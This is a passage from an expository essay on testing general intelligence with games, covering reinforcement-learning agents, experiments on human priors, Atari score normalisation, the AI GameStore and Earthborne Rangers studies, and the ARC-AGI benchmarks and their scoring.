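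DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, AdA, followed in 2023. It got several attempts at each new task and had to find out by experiment what happened when objects touched, because hidden rules could turn two objects into a third. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, and it improved by remembering its earlier attempts. On the researchers' held-out tasks, it adapted within minutes, about as quickly as the people they tested. This counters the complaint that reinforcement learning always needs years of play, although AdA could learn quickly only after an enormous amount of training. Its world can generate some 10⁴⁰ tasks, but their range may still be narrow because they all share the same body, physics and vocabulary of goals.

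Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseus*, tested transfer between two commercial games. They started with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that handles images and text, and showed it about 5,000 annotated frames of Super Mario Land. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on five levels, rewarding it for moving forward. Its average distance on those levels rose from 270 to 1,512, out of a possible 2,316. The best of the much larger models they compared it with reached 513.

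They reported the following gains over the original model in other conditions:

| Test | Starting points | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The five training levels | Start of each level | about 460% |
| The five training levels | Ten chosen moments per level | 32.2% |
| Five other levels of the same game | Ten chosen moments per level | 41.5% |
| All 32 levels of Super Mario Bros. | Start of each level | 23.1% |

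From similar starting points, the agent gained slightly more on the new levels than on the old ones. Comparing 460% with 41.5% without accounting for the starting points would wrongly suggest that it lost most of its skill on new levels. Those levels had supplied some of the annotated frames, so they weren't wholly new, but the agent had never played them for reward. The big drop, from about 460% to 23.1%, came when the game changed, even though both games involve a plumber running to the right.

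### Small changes to familiar games

A stricter test of what an agent has learned is to keep the game and change a detail. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built Procgen in 2020 to run one version of this test. A program generates new levels for each of its 16 games, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Agents trained on a few hundred levels often did far better on those than on new ones. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do equally well on new ones.

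Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on Procgen in the unlimited setting, in which the game keeps producing new levels throughout training, so its good result doesn't measure this gap. An agent can't do well in that setting by memorising levels, so the result is evidence that DreamerV3 learned a policy that works across a whole game, but not that it could have done so from a few examples.

The Atari games don't vary in this way, and agents trained on them can fail when a game changes slightly. Ken Kansky and colleagues showed in 2017 that an agent skilled at Breakout failed when they moved its paddle slightly up the screen. Luo and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which agents failed similarly when Atari games were switched to their alternative modes. Such changes could make a game harder, and people might stumble too, so Quentin Delfosse and colleagues tested easier versions of the games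 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Are Not Even Close to Human Intelligence* (2025). The agents' scores still dropped sharply. In one version of Pong, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. That should help, but an agent that has learned to position its paddle by watching the opponent loses its cue.

During training, the opponent's paddle and the ball moved together, so the agent earned the same reward for following either one. A person would follow the ball because they already know what a ball is. This is a fair defence of the learning algorithm, which optimised the reward its designers set, but the trained policy still mastered the game without learning to play it in the sense most people mean.

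Newer agents built on language models already have information about balls and can read instructions, but they also form habits in training. The ByteDance researchers found that Game-TARS sometimes pressed the space bar to jump, as in most of its training games, even after they had told it that the jump key was the up arrow. They addressed this by randomly shuffling the keys during training and stating the current controls each time. XLand and Procgen also support the idea that an agent copes with a kind of change if its training included enough changes of that kind. This method is effective, but designers must anticipate what will vary.

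### From many games to general intelligence

Inferring general intelligence from mastery of many games requires different assumptions for different agents. For DreamerV3, one must assume that the method works beyond games and simulations, and that a method counts as intelligent even if none of the agents it produces is general. The first assumption is hard to defend because each of the 150 tasks came with a numerical reward and a world in which the agent could fail millions of times without harm, and few jobs offer either. For Game-TARS and NitroGen, one must assume that people have already recorded themselves doing whatever the agent will need to do. For AdA, one must assume that the tasks of ordinary life resemble those from its generator.

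David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made a more ambitious argument in *Reward is enough* (2021), using the example of a squirrel trying to get as many nuts as possible. It would need to see nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its store, and guess whether other squirrels are watching. Nobody has to specify these abilities separately, because each helps the squirrel get nuts. Silver and colleagues propose that, in a rich enough world, an agent that maximised even a simple reward would likewise have to acquire language, social skill and general intelligence. They conjecture that a sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning agent would acquire them in practice.

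The first part of this is persuasive, and it is close to a truism on Legg and Hutter's definition, which measures intelligence by reward. The conjecture about practice is a much stronger claim. Even if general intelligence would earn the most reward, an algorithm might never find it, or might take impractically long. Silver and colleagues say they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. Agent57 used 47 years of play per Atari game, which is a reason to take this problem seriously, although AdA gives some reason to think the amount of experience needed can fall.

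The argument also assumes a world that requires generality. Breakout doesn't, so a narrow policy can get a nearly perfect score. Atari agents' success and their failure to become general are therefore equally weak evidence, for and against the conjecture respectively. XLand is a better test because its tasks vary, and its agents became more general, as the theory predicts, though only within that world.

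Critics have also asked whether a single number can express what an agent ought to do. Peter Vamplew and colleagues, in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), argue that real goals often conflict and that an agent should keep track of them separately. In practice, somebody also has to supply the number. In *Odysseus*, the researchers used Mario's horizontal position, which they read from the game's memory. The SIMA Team observes that researchers had long avoided asking which goal an agent should pursue and how to tell whether it is making progress, but that they cannot avoid these questions in open-ended worlds.

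One of DreamerV3's results looks like a direct counterexample to the hypothesis that reward is enough. Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals from shaping the world model and found that performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct the input image, a task that doesn't involve reward. Silver and colleagues could reply that reward is the agent's purpose but needn't be its only source of information, since a good model of the world helps it earn reward. That reply saves the hypothesis but makes it less useful as a guide to building agents. If an agent learns mostly from prediction, an engineer can't use the hypothesis to choose which predictions it should learn from.

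### Reward and language models

Reasoning models combine prediction with reward. In one common method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program checks each one. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct answers are then 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm makes the words in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. Because the model doesn't need to be shown a solution, reinforcement learning can take it beyond what its training text demonstrates, as Hafner and colleagues note.

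This works less well when success depends on a long series of decisions. In its simplest form, GRPO gives every word of an answer the same credit, but a game of Super Mario Land can last more than 100 turns, and a good jump may come just before a fatal one. Shi and colleagues found that training with GRPO was unstable in this game. They had much more success when they added a critic to judge each turn. The critic was a small image network of the kind that game-playing agents have used for years.

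They also compared the language model with a small network that started from random weights. The small network needed about twice as many samples to do as well, even though they had cut its choices from 22 button combinations to 8 sensible ones and left the language model with the full set. Training with reward made the language model much better at Mario but changed its scores on general tests of mathematics and image understanding by less than two percentage points, so its broader abilities had come from elsewhere.

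The most advanced such combinations can now handle games that defeated earlier agents. Astra's nearly full score on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games is one example. Luo and colleagues also report that four agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon defeated the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final boss, starting from a random world. The single run took about 27 hours on the Easy setting, and the agents wrote 2,783 programs during it. They used a library of ready-made commands instead of a keyboard and mouse, so they avoided much of what makes the game hard for an agent like SIMA 2.

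They also didn't have to react quickly, which is still a weakness of models that think before they act. On four public game benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.1 points when the game paused to let it think and 17.6 when the game kept running. An 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically on gameplay fell only from 33.9 to 29.5, so it outscored GPT-5.6 Sol when the game kept running. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same problem in a separate test with six types of game. It took about 19 seconds to respond, and it beat a faster model in five of the six when the game waited. When the game didn't wait, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, and the faster model averaged 13.5.

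## People and machines compared on the same games

People playing a new video game usually climb ladders and avoid spikes without instructions, and make progress within minutes. Most agents trained from scratch need days or years of play. People may have a much better way of learning, or they may have already learned most of what the game requires before they start.

### Hiding what people already know

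In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested the second explanation by changing how a game looks without changing how it works. They began with a small platform game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 inputs. Forty others played a version with new textures that disguised everything in it, and took two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learning agent needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

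For the main experiment, the researchers built a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy and spikes. Nobody told the players the goal. Each version of the game kept players from using one of their priors, meaning the knowledge or assumptions they brought to it. A new group of 120 people played each version.

| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
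|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Textures fill the empty space, so platforms and ladders don't stand out | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects look like something else, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Textures fill the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
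| Decoy blocks hide where the real objects are | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues are missing | 20 minutes | 40 |

Turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes. The 20 minutes in the last row may be an underestimate, because so many people gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

The players' routes show how they had relied on the pictures. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Adding decoys hurt performance more than using plain blocks alone, because people assume that anything that stands out is worth visiting, and the decoys made everything stand out.

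Dubey and colleagues tested whether the altered versions were just harder to see by making similar changes to the small game and giving them to the learning agent. The agent did about as well as before when they disguised the objects, added decoys or hid the platforms. It needed nearly twice as many inputs when things of the same kind no longer looked alike, probably because the design of its image network relies on that similarity. The test is imperfect because the agent couldn't solve the larger game that people had played, and the averages include only the runs in which it succeeded.

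The experiment supports LeCun's claim that human-centred tests favour humans. A game designer draws a key and a door for players who already know what keys are for, so a fast completion time partly measures how well the game fits the player's knowledge. That knowledge can also mislead players. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and earned almost four times as much as they did.

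But priors of this kind don't explain the whole gap. With everything disguised, people still finished the small game with about 600 times fewer inputs than the agent. They kept some advantages, since things still fell and the left arrow still moved the character left. Dubey and colleagues also made a version without these advantages and struggled badly with it themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. Nobody can test a person with no priors, so no experiment of this kind can fully separate what people know from how well they learn.

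### Frostbite and theory-based learning

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by Brenden Lake and colleagues, made the gap between people and machines famous with the Atari game Frostbite. The player must jump between ice floes to build an igloo before freezing to death. After 924 hours of play, DeepMind's 2015 agent reached less than 10% of a professional human tester's score. Later versions came close to the tester's score or beat it, but they were still hardly better than random after their first few hours of play.

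Lake and colleagues were more impressed that people can also explain the game to a friend, cope when its appearance changes, and take up a new goal such as getting the lowest possible score, none of which the trained agent could do.

A reviewer of an early draft objected that people and the agent were solving different tasks, rather than the same task in different ways, because the agent also had to learn to see. Lake and colleagues largely accepted the point, writing that people "never start completely from scratch". They concluded that machines should also take on the human task of learning new games using rich prior knowledge.

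*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent. EMPA starts every game with general concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. It considers many possible sets of rules and favours those that best explain what it has seen. To learn more, it brings together kinds of object it hasn't yet seen touch. It then simulates the game under the most probable rules and searches for a way to win.

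The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people and two standard agents on 90 simple games. One of the standard agents was DDQN, an improved version of the 2015 Atari agent. They measured learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{c}{n} \times \frac{c}{s}$$

Here c is how many levels the player finished, n is how many the game has, and s is how many steps the player took.

In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA completed all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person, so its efficiency is at least 5/5 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. DDQN took 250,000 steps to complete two levels and never completed the others. Even without counting its later steps, its efficiency is 2/5 × 2/250,000, or 0.0000032, which is over 1,500 times lower than EMPA's.

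EMPA was within a factor of ten of people's efficiency on 79 of the 90 games and was more efficient than people on roughly two-thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, or a few minutes of play, and at that point the standard agents were still acting at random.

The result makes a strong case that suitable knowledge accounts for much of the human advantage. But EMPA was exceptionally well suited to these games. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to interpret a picture. It also expressed its guesses in a subset of the programming language in which all the games were written. With ten kinds of object, that language allows more than 10³⁷ different games, so finding the right rules was an achievement, but EMPA never had to consider whether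 the answer lay outside the language. Tsividis and colleagues say they included the standard agents to measure the value of human-like knowledge, not as fair rivals. They put its potential value at a thousandfold gain in efficiency.

### What "human-level" meant on Atari

Speed is only half of the comparison. The other half is the final score, and claims of human-level or superhuman play on Atari nearly always rest on one formula:

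$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{tester} - \text{random}}$$

On Frostbite, random play scored about 65 points, the human tester scored 4,335 and the 2015 agent scored 328. The agent therefore beat random play by 263 points and the tester beat it by 4,270, which gives the agent a normalised score of about 6%. DeepMind counted anything above 75% as human-level.

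The usual standard for human performance on Atari games is the score of one tester with two hours of practice. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced that score with the world record for each game. The median record is about 4,400% on the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, which shows how low the old standard was.

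In Bowling, random play earns about 23 points, the tester earned about 155, and the record is 300, a perfect game. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) reports an average of 191 for an agent called Muesli. That is 168 points above random play, compared with 132 for the tester and 277 for the record. Muesli therefore scores 127% relative to the tester, which counts as superhuman, but only 61% relative to the record.

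The change was much greater for Rainbow, which combined six improvements to the original algorithm and was the other standard agent compared with EMPA. Its median score fell from about 200% of the tester's to 4.2% of the record, and it beat the record in only two of 58 games. Toromanoff and colleagues then retrained it under stricter rules. The console sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so that a memorised sequence of moves would fail, and the agent no longer got a signal when it lost a life. Its median fell to 2.6% of the record.

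The record-holders had played for hours, while Rainbow had been stopped after 30 minutes, but removing the limit raised the retrained agent's median only to 2.8%. By 2021 the best agents in the review had medians of about 50%. The gap had narrowed quickly, but many scores described as superhuman were still well below what people had achieved.

World records are also a biased standard, because they are the best games ever played by the most dedicated of a great many people, and Toromanoff and colleagues compared them with an agent's average over 100 games. But an agent that has played for 38 days isn't a beginner. The tester's score is a reasonable standard for how well someone plays after an afternoon. Many papers instead used it to support claims that agents had surpassed humanity, for which the world record is a reasonable standard.

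### AI GameStore

Apart from EMPA, the agents in these experiments started with almost no knowledge of the world, which put them at a disadvantage to people. Language models are trained on a large share of what people have written, including descriptions of keys, ladders and igloos. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge lets them pick up a new game as people do. The team included several researchers who had worked on the earlier studies of Frostbite, EMPA and human priors, as well as Hernández-Orallo, who had spent years trying to build tests that favoured no species.

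This time he and his colleagues openly used humans as the standard. They propose to measure "human-like general intelligence" by how well a machine learns all the games that people could design and enjoy, compared with people given the same time or experience. They call this set of games the Multiverse of Human Games. A game counts for more if people are more likely to create it and pass it on. Universal intelligence gives most of its weight to environments with short programs, and Ying and colleagues object that people would never build or enjoy most of these environments.

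They justify using games by arguing that play exists to prepare people for life. Children and young animals learn by playing, and cultures keep the games that exercise useful skills, such as planning, navigation and guessing what a rival intends. A machine that could learn any game people might invent would therefore need most of the abilities people use outside games.

This handles the problem of choosing tasks better than most approaches, because millions of designers and players choose the games instead of one research team. But people also keep games because they are fun, and much of life is not fun. No popular game resembles caring for a parent for a decade, and most games make it clear when something has gone well. Success across the whole Multiverse would be very impressive, but it might not require abilities that nobody enjoys using.

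The first version covers a small part of that space. The researchers collected 7,500 chart entries from Apple's App Store (the top 100 in five categories in 15 countries) and added 500 independent games from Steam. They kept well-reviewed games that a model judged playable within a few minutes, easy to score and simple to rebuild. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a new version of each game from its description, another program looked for bugs, and one of the researchers played it and asked for corrections. Each game took about half an hour to make, and the researchers stopped at 100.

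In the study, 106 people each played ten games for two minutes apiece, with no second session. The models also got two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while they processed screenshots, updated their notes and chose actions for the next second. Overall, the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people. In the scores below, 100 is the median person's result on each game.

| Model | Score over 100 games | 95% confidence interval |
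|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.3 | 5.9–11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.7 | 5.5–10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 5.4–10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1 | 5.1–9.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.1 | 4.4–8.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.9 | 4.3–7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.7 | 3.4–6.4 |

GPT-5.2's score in the first row, about 8% of the human median, is a geometric mean across all the games, and few of its results on individual games were close to it. The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and scored 10–30% of the human median on most of the others. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes a root, and the researchers counted any score below 1 as 1. Under that rule, a model that scored 25 on 65 games and 0 on the other 35 would have a geometric mean of 8.1 and an ordinary average of 16.6. With a minimum of 0.1 instead, its geometric mean would be 3.6. The models were clearly far behind people,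 but the exact size of the gap depends on the arbitrary choice of minimum score.

The models did about as badly on puzzles and other games that don't need quick, precise movements, so slow reactions weren't the main cause of their poor results. They did worst on games that needed memory, planning or working out hidden rules. In a puzzle about sorting coloured water, GPT-5.2 kept trying a pour that the rules forbade. People made the same mistake early on but soon stopped. In a game based on Angry Birds, GPT-5.2 often fired away from the target. The ranking of these weaknesses is less certain than the overall result, since only three of the 100 games were mainly about discovering rules and none was mainly about memory.

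The comparison also favoured people in a way that the time limit doesn't correct. Ying and colleagues chose the original games because they were hugely popular, so many participants had probably played them or very similar games. Players can use that experience within two minutes, but those without it have little time to learn. The test therefore measures how well a player does on first seeing a game more than how fast it learns.

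Ying and colleagues later ran Claude Opus 4.6 inside the Claude Code agent software on the ten games they had made public. It scored 12.5, compared with 5.9 for Opus 4.5 on the same games with the original harness. They attribute the difference to the software, but they had also changed the model. The difference could be due to chance, since with only ten games the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about 2 to 17. Their results don't include GPT-6 Astra or any other model from late 2026.

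### Learning a new game as fast as a person

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, called general video game playing the ideal testbed for AGI research in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016). A more recent paper by Togelius and colleagues, summarised in NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, argues that AI still fails this test. A truly general player should learn a game it has never seen in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without vast amounts of simulated play.

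Togelius and colleagues think each existing approach fails for a different reason. Reinforcement learning needs far too much play and produces agents that can fail after small changes. Planning programs need a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern games don't provide. Language models have learned from text instead of sequences of moves, often depend on software built for one game, and have no good way to build up knowledge over long periods of play. Togelius and colleagues explain the models' skill at programming by treating programming as a game with clear rules and quick feedback, on which the models have had enormous amounts of practice.

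*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, provides strong evidence for the last complaint about language models. It describes a test of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The models had the rulebook, took notes and played up to 30 times. They were told that only the last fifth of their games would count, so experimenting early would not hurt their scores. Yet they tried few kinds of deck and showed no improvement. An expert human had scored 20 out of 21, far above any of the models.

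That changed within months. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Ten games would take a person 20 to 40 hours, close to the amount of time Togelius and colleagues had in mind. The inability of mid-2026 models to learn from long practice was therefore not a permanent limit.

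Astra's results on ARC Prize's puzzle games also count against the claim, since it needed fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of the levels. Two other recent successes are less relevant because they involve famous games with plenty of advice online, so they show skill but not that the models learned something new. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes an enthusiast's experiment in which Astra finished the three-dimensional puzzle game Portal. The game paused while Astra thought, and the enthusiast warned against treating the run as a benchmark. Simon Chen's *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (2026) reports that models which could barely beat that card game some months earlier now win over 90% of the time on the easiest setting and up to 20% on the hardest.

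Earthborne Rangers and ARC Prize's puzzles also don't advance until the player acts. Most video games keep running, and models that think before they act have done very badly in those conditions. The claim that AI can't learn any unfamiliar game at a human pace is now too strong. The narrower claim that AI can't learn fast-moving commercial games at that pace when no model has seen them still fits the evidence, but fully testing it would mean giving a current model tens of hours with a newly released game.

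### "It failed a task that is easy for us"

In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how that ability shows on a particular occasion. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and one who panics in an exam may have competence and still fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Chaz Firestone's 2020 argument that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. It gives cognitive scientists a reason to question the common view that a silly mistake proves a machine doesn't understand anything.

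Those two students come from Millière and Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). They point out that psychologists apply the distinction to both people's successes and their failures, but that researchers testing language models almost always apply it only to successes. These researchers look for tricks that would explain away a model's success, but seldom for obstacles that would explain its failure. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a sensible wish to avoid attributing human qualities to machines, but they think it replaces one bias with another.

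A related bias makes people look better than they are. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls it "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting a model to be almost perfect at grammar while excusing people's errors as slips. The July results from Earthborne Rangers could easily mislead in this way. The human standard was a single expert, whereas Epoch AI guessed that a newcomer would score between 0 and 8 out of 21, and expected the models to beat many inexperienced players on a first attempt. (The failure to improve was still a real weakness.)

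When a machine fails a task that people find easy, one response is to ask what makes the task easy for people, change that and test again. When Dubey and colleagues did this with people, a game that had taken them two minutes took twenty. Test conditions can be changed for machines too. Astra's score on ARC Prize's games became nearly perfect once it could keep its hidden reasoning between moves, so most of its earlier failures had come from the conditions of the test. In July, Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice on Earthborne Rangers, but they gained only 2 to 3.5 points out of 21. A more detailed guide that Epoch AI wrote later helped more, which shows how hard it is to know when enough obstacles have been removed.

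A defender who blames a failure on the test needs separate evidence that the model has the ability. Otherwise, they could excuse every failure this way. For instance, *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how a model that can't answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format may still give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one. There is no such evidence to excuse GPT-5.2's repeated illegal pours, so for now they count against it.

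Whether a comparison is fair also depends on its purpose. In a discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with a self-driving car's vast training, because the teenager also has years of life experience. But he says his point was that AGI doesn't yet exist. A comparison that is unfair as a measure of how two systems learn can still be fair as a measure of what they can do once trained. Purpose also matters when judging slow reactions. A 19-second pause is little evidence of whether a model understands a puzzle's rules, but a driver who takes that long to respond can't drive in traffic.

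## ARC-AGI and the speed of learning something new

In all these comparisons on games, it is hard to tell how much of a player's success came from what it already knew. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, built a definition of intelligence around that problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce as much of it as they like, either by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying so much training data that the system rarely meets anything unfamiliar. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat champion players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win within days.

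Chollet's alternative is skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. If two players end up equally good, the one that needed less prior knowledge and experience is more intelligent by this measure.

### The formula and an example

Slightly simplified, Chollet's measure is

$$I = \operatorname{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

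In the fraction, P is the share of the solution to task T that the system had before it started (its priors), and E is the share that its training data supplied (its experience). GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share that even the best explanation of the training data leaves out. Chollet measures all three relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. C is one possible course of training that brings the system to the required skill level, θ, and p is the probability of that course. The weight ω represents how much the task matters, and Avg is the average over all tasks in the chosen range.

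Suppose the shortest program that wins a certain game is 100 bits long, and two systems both learn to win. (The numbers are invented, since nobody can measure these quantities for a real game.)

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Experience | 20 bits | 70 bits |
| Left for the system to work out | 60 bits | 10 bits |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 | 10 ÷ 90 = 0.11 |

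A and B play equally well, but on this task A is more than 13 times as intelligent as B, because B had practised on so many similar games that it had little left to discover.

The formula has the same practical defects as universal intelligence, because it also relies on shortest programs and on somebody's choice of tasks and weights. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence is just skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence. People also call someone intelligent for reasoning well with knowledge that took decades to acquire, which supports that doubt.

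### Why the test starts from human knowledge

A fair test of learning has to account for what each test-taker already knows. Nobody can remove a person's innate knowledge, so Chollet proposed designing tasks that rely on it and letting machines have the same knowledge. He took his list of innate knowledge from developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke, who think infants have a small stock of "core knowledge" from birth or soon after. According to this view, infants expect objects to persist and to move as wholes, and they distinguish things that pursue goals from things that don't. They also have a sense of small numbers and basic geometry. A task that needs only this knowledge gives no advantage to someone who can read or has been to school.

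This makes ARC-AGI human-centred by design. Hernández-Orallo's team had avoided ordinary grids in their universal test because people have a built-in sense of direction, but Chollet used them. A machine or an animal with different innate knowledge could learn very efficiently in its own surroundings and still fail ARC-AGI.

Chollet accepts that people are specialised. He points out that they are very good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. He argues, however, that generality means nothing without some range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one people know how to assess. He therefore claims to measure only a human-like form of general intelligence, which is consistent with his argument but more modest than the name ARC-AGI suggests.

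A harder problem is that a shared list of priors doesn't give the test-takers equal knowledge. An adult has decades of experience and a language model has been trained on much of the internet, and the designers can only try to make that knowledge useless. This is worth trying, because the experiments with disguised platform games showed how much people gain from recognising a key or a ladder. But they can't guarantee that a model hasn't been trained on similar tasks.

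### Two sets of puzzles

Chollet published his puzzles with the 2019 paper as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, each starting grid contains several small shapes, and the answer is a copy of the shape that appears most often. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

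Chollet himself listed several weaknesses in the benchmark. He had no way to calculate the generalisation difficulty of a puzzle. He also hadn't shown that success on the puzzles predicts success at anything else, which matters a great deal for any claim about general intelligence.

Methods that were improving scores on other benchmarks worked poorly on these puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% by trying a huge number of combinations of handwritten operations. Language models grew larger but did not get much better at the puzzles. The best contest entry reached 53.5% in 2024, mainly through test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. Reasoning models made the next big advance, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

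ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules or give symbols a meaning. In one, a strip of the grid shows a few coloured shapes with different numbers of holes. The solver has to use the strip as a key and colour each of the other shapes according to its number of holes. People take about five minutes on average to solve these puzzles. The winning contest entry scored 24% in 2025, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second.

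ARC Prize suspects that some of this success came from training on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles. Developers can use a model to invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the answers, train on the working, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are the correct colours for the numbers in ARC puzzles, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the model was trained on a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how many puzzles the model would have failed without it.

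A system can also do fairly well with almost no experience and still be narrow. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Its skill-acquisition efficiency on those puzzles must be high, since it had almost no training data. But like the method that topped SuperARC, it can't hold a conversation. Chollet's measure rewards efficiency over a range of tasks, and grid puzzles cover very little of the range people mean by "general".

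### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can use a few keys, an undo button and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

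In the game cd82, for example, the screen shows a target pattern in the top left corner and a container elsewhere. The player has to discover that one key turns the container and another dips it in paint, and then realise that the goal is to reproduce the pattern. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 8 of the 11 people who tried this game finished it.

The designers allowed no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. Using a test from compression theory, they considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. Outside the easy first level, a player pressing keys at random was supposed to finish a level at most once in 10,000 attempts.

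To measure human performance, the foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people attempted each game, once each. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the result as "Humans score 100%", meaning that at least two people finished every game, which the foundation's rule for keeping games guaranteed. In the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The typical tester would therefore fail to finish more than half of the games, and the private games used for official scores are harder. The 100% is a group's combined result, whereas a model has to finish every game alone.

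### The score and the change of baseline

A model's score depends on how many moves it makes as well as how far it gets. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of moves the model took, the score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115%. Squaring makes waste expensive. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

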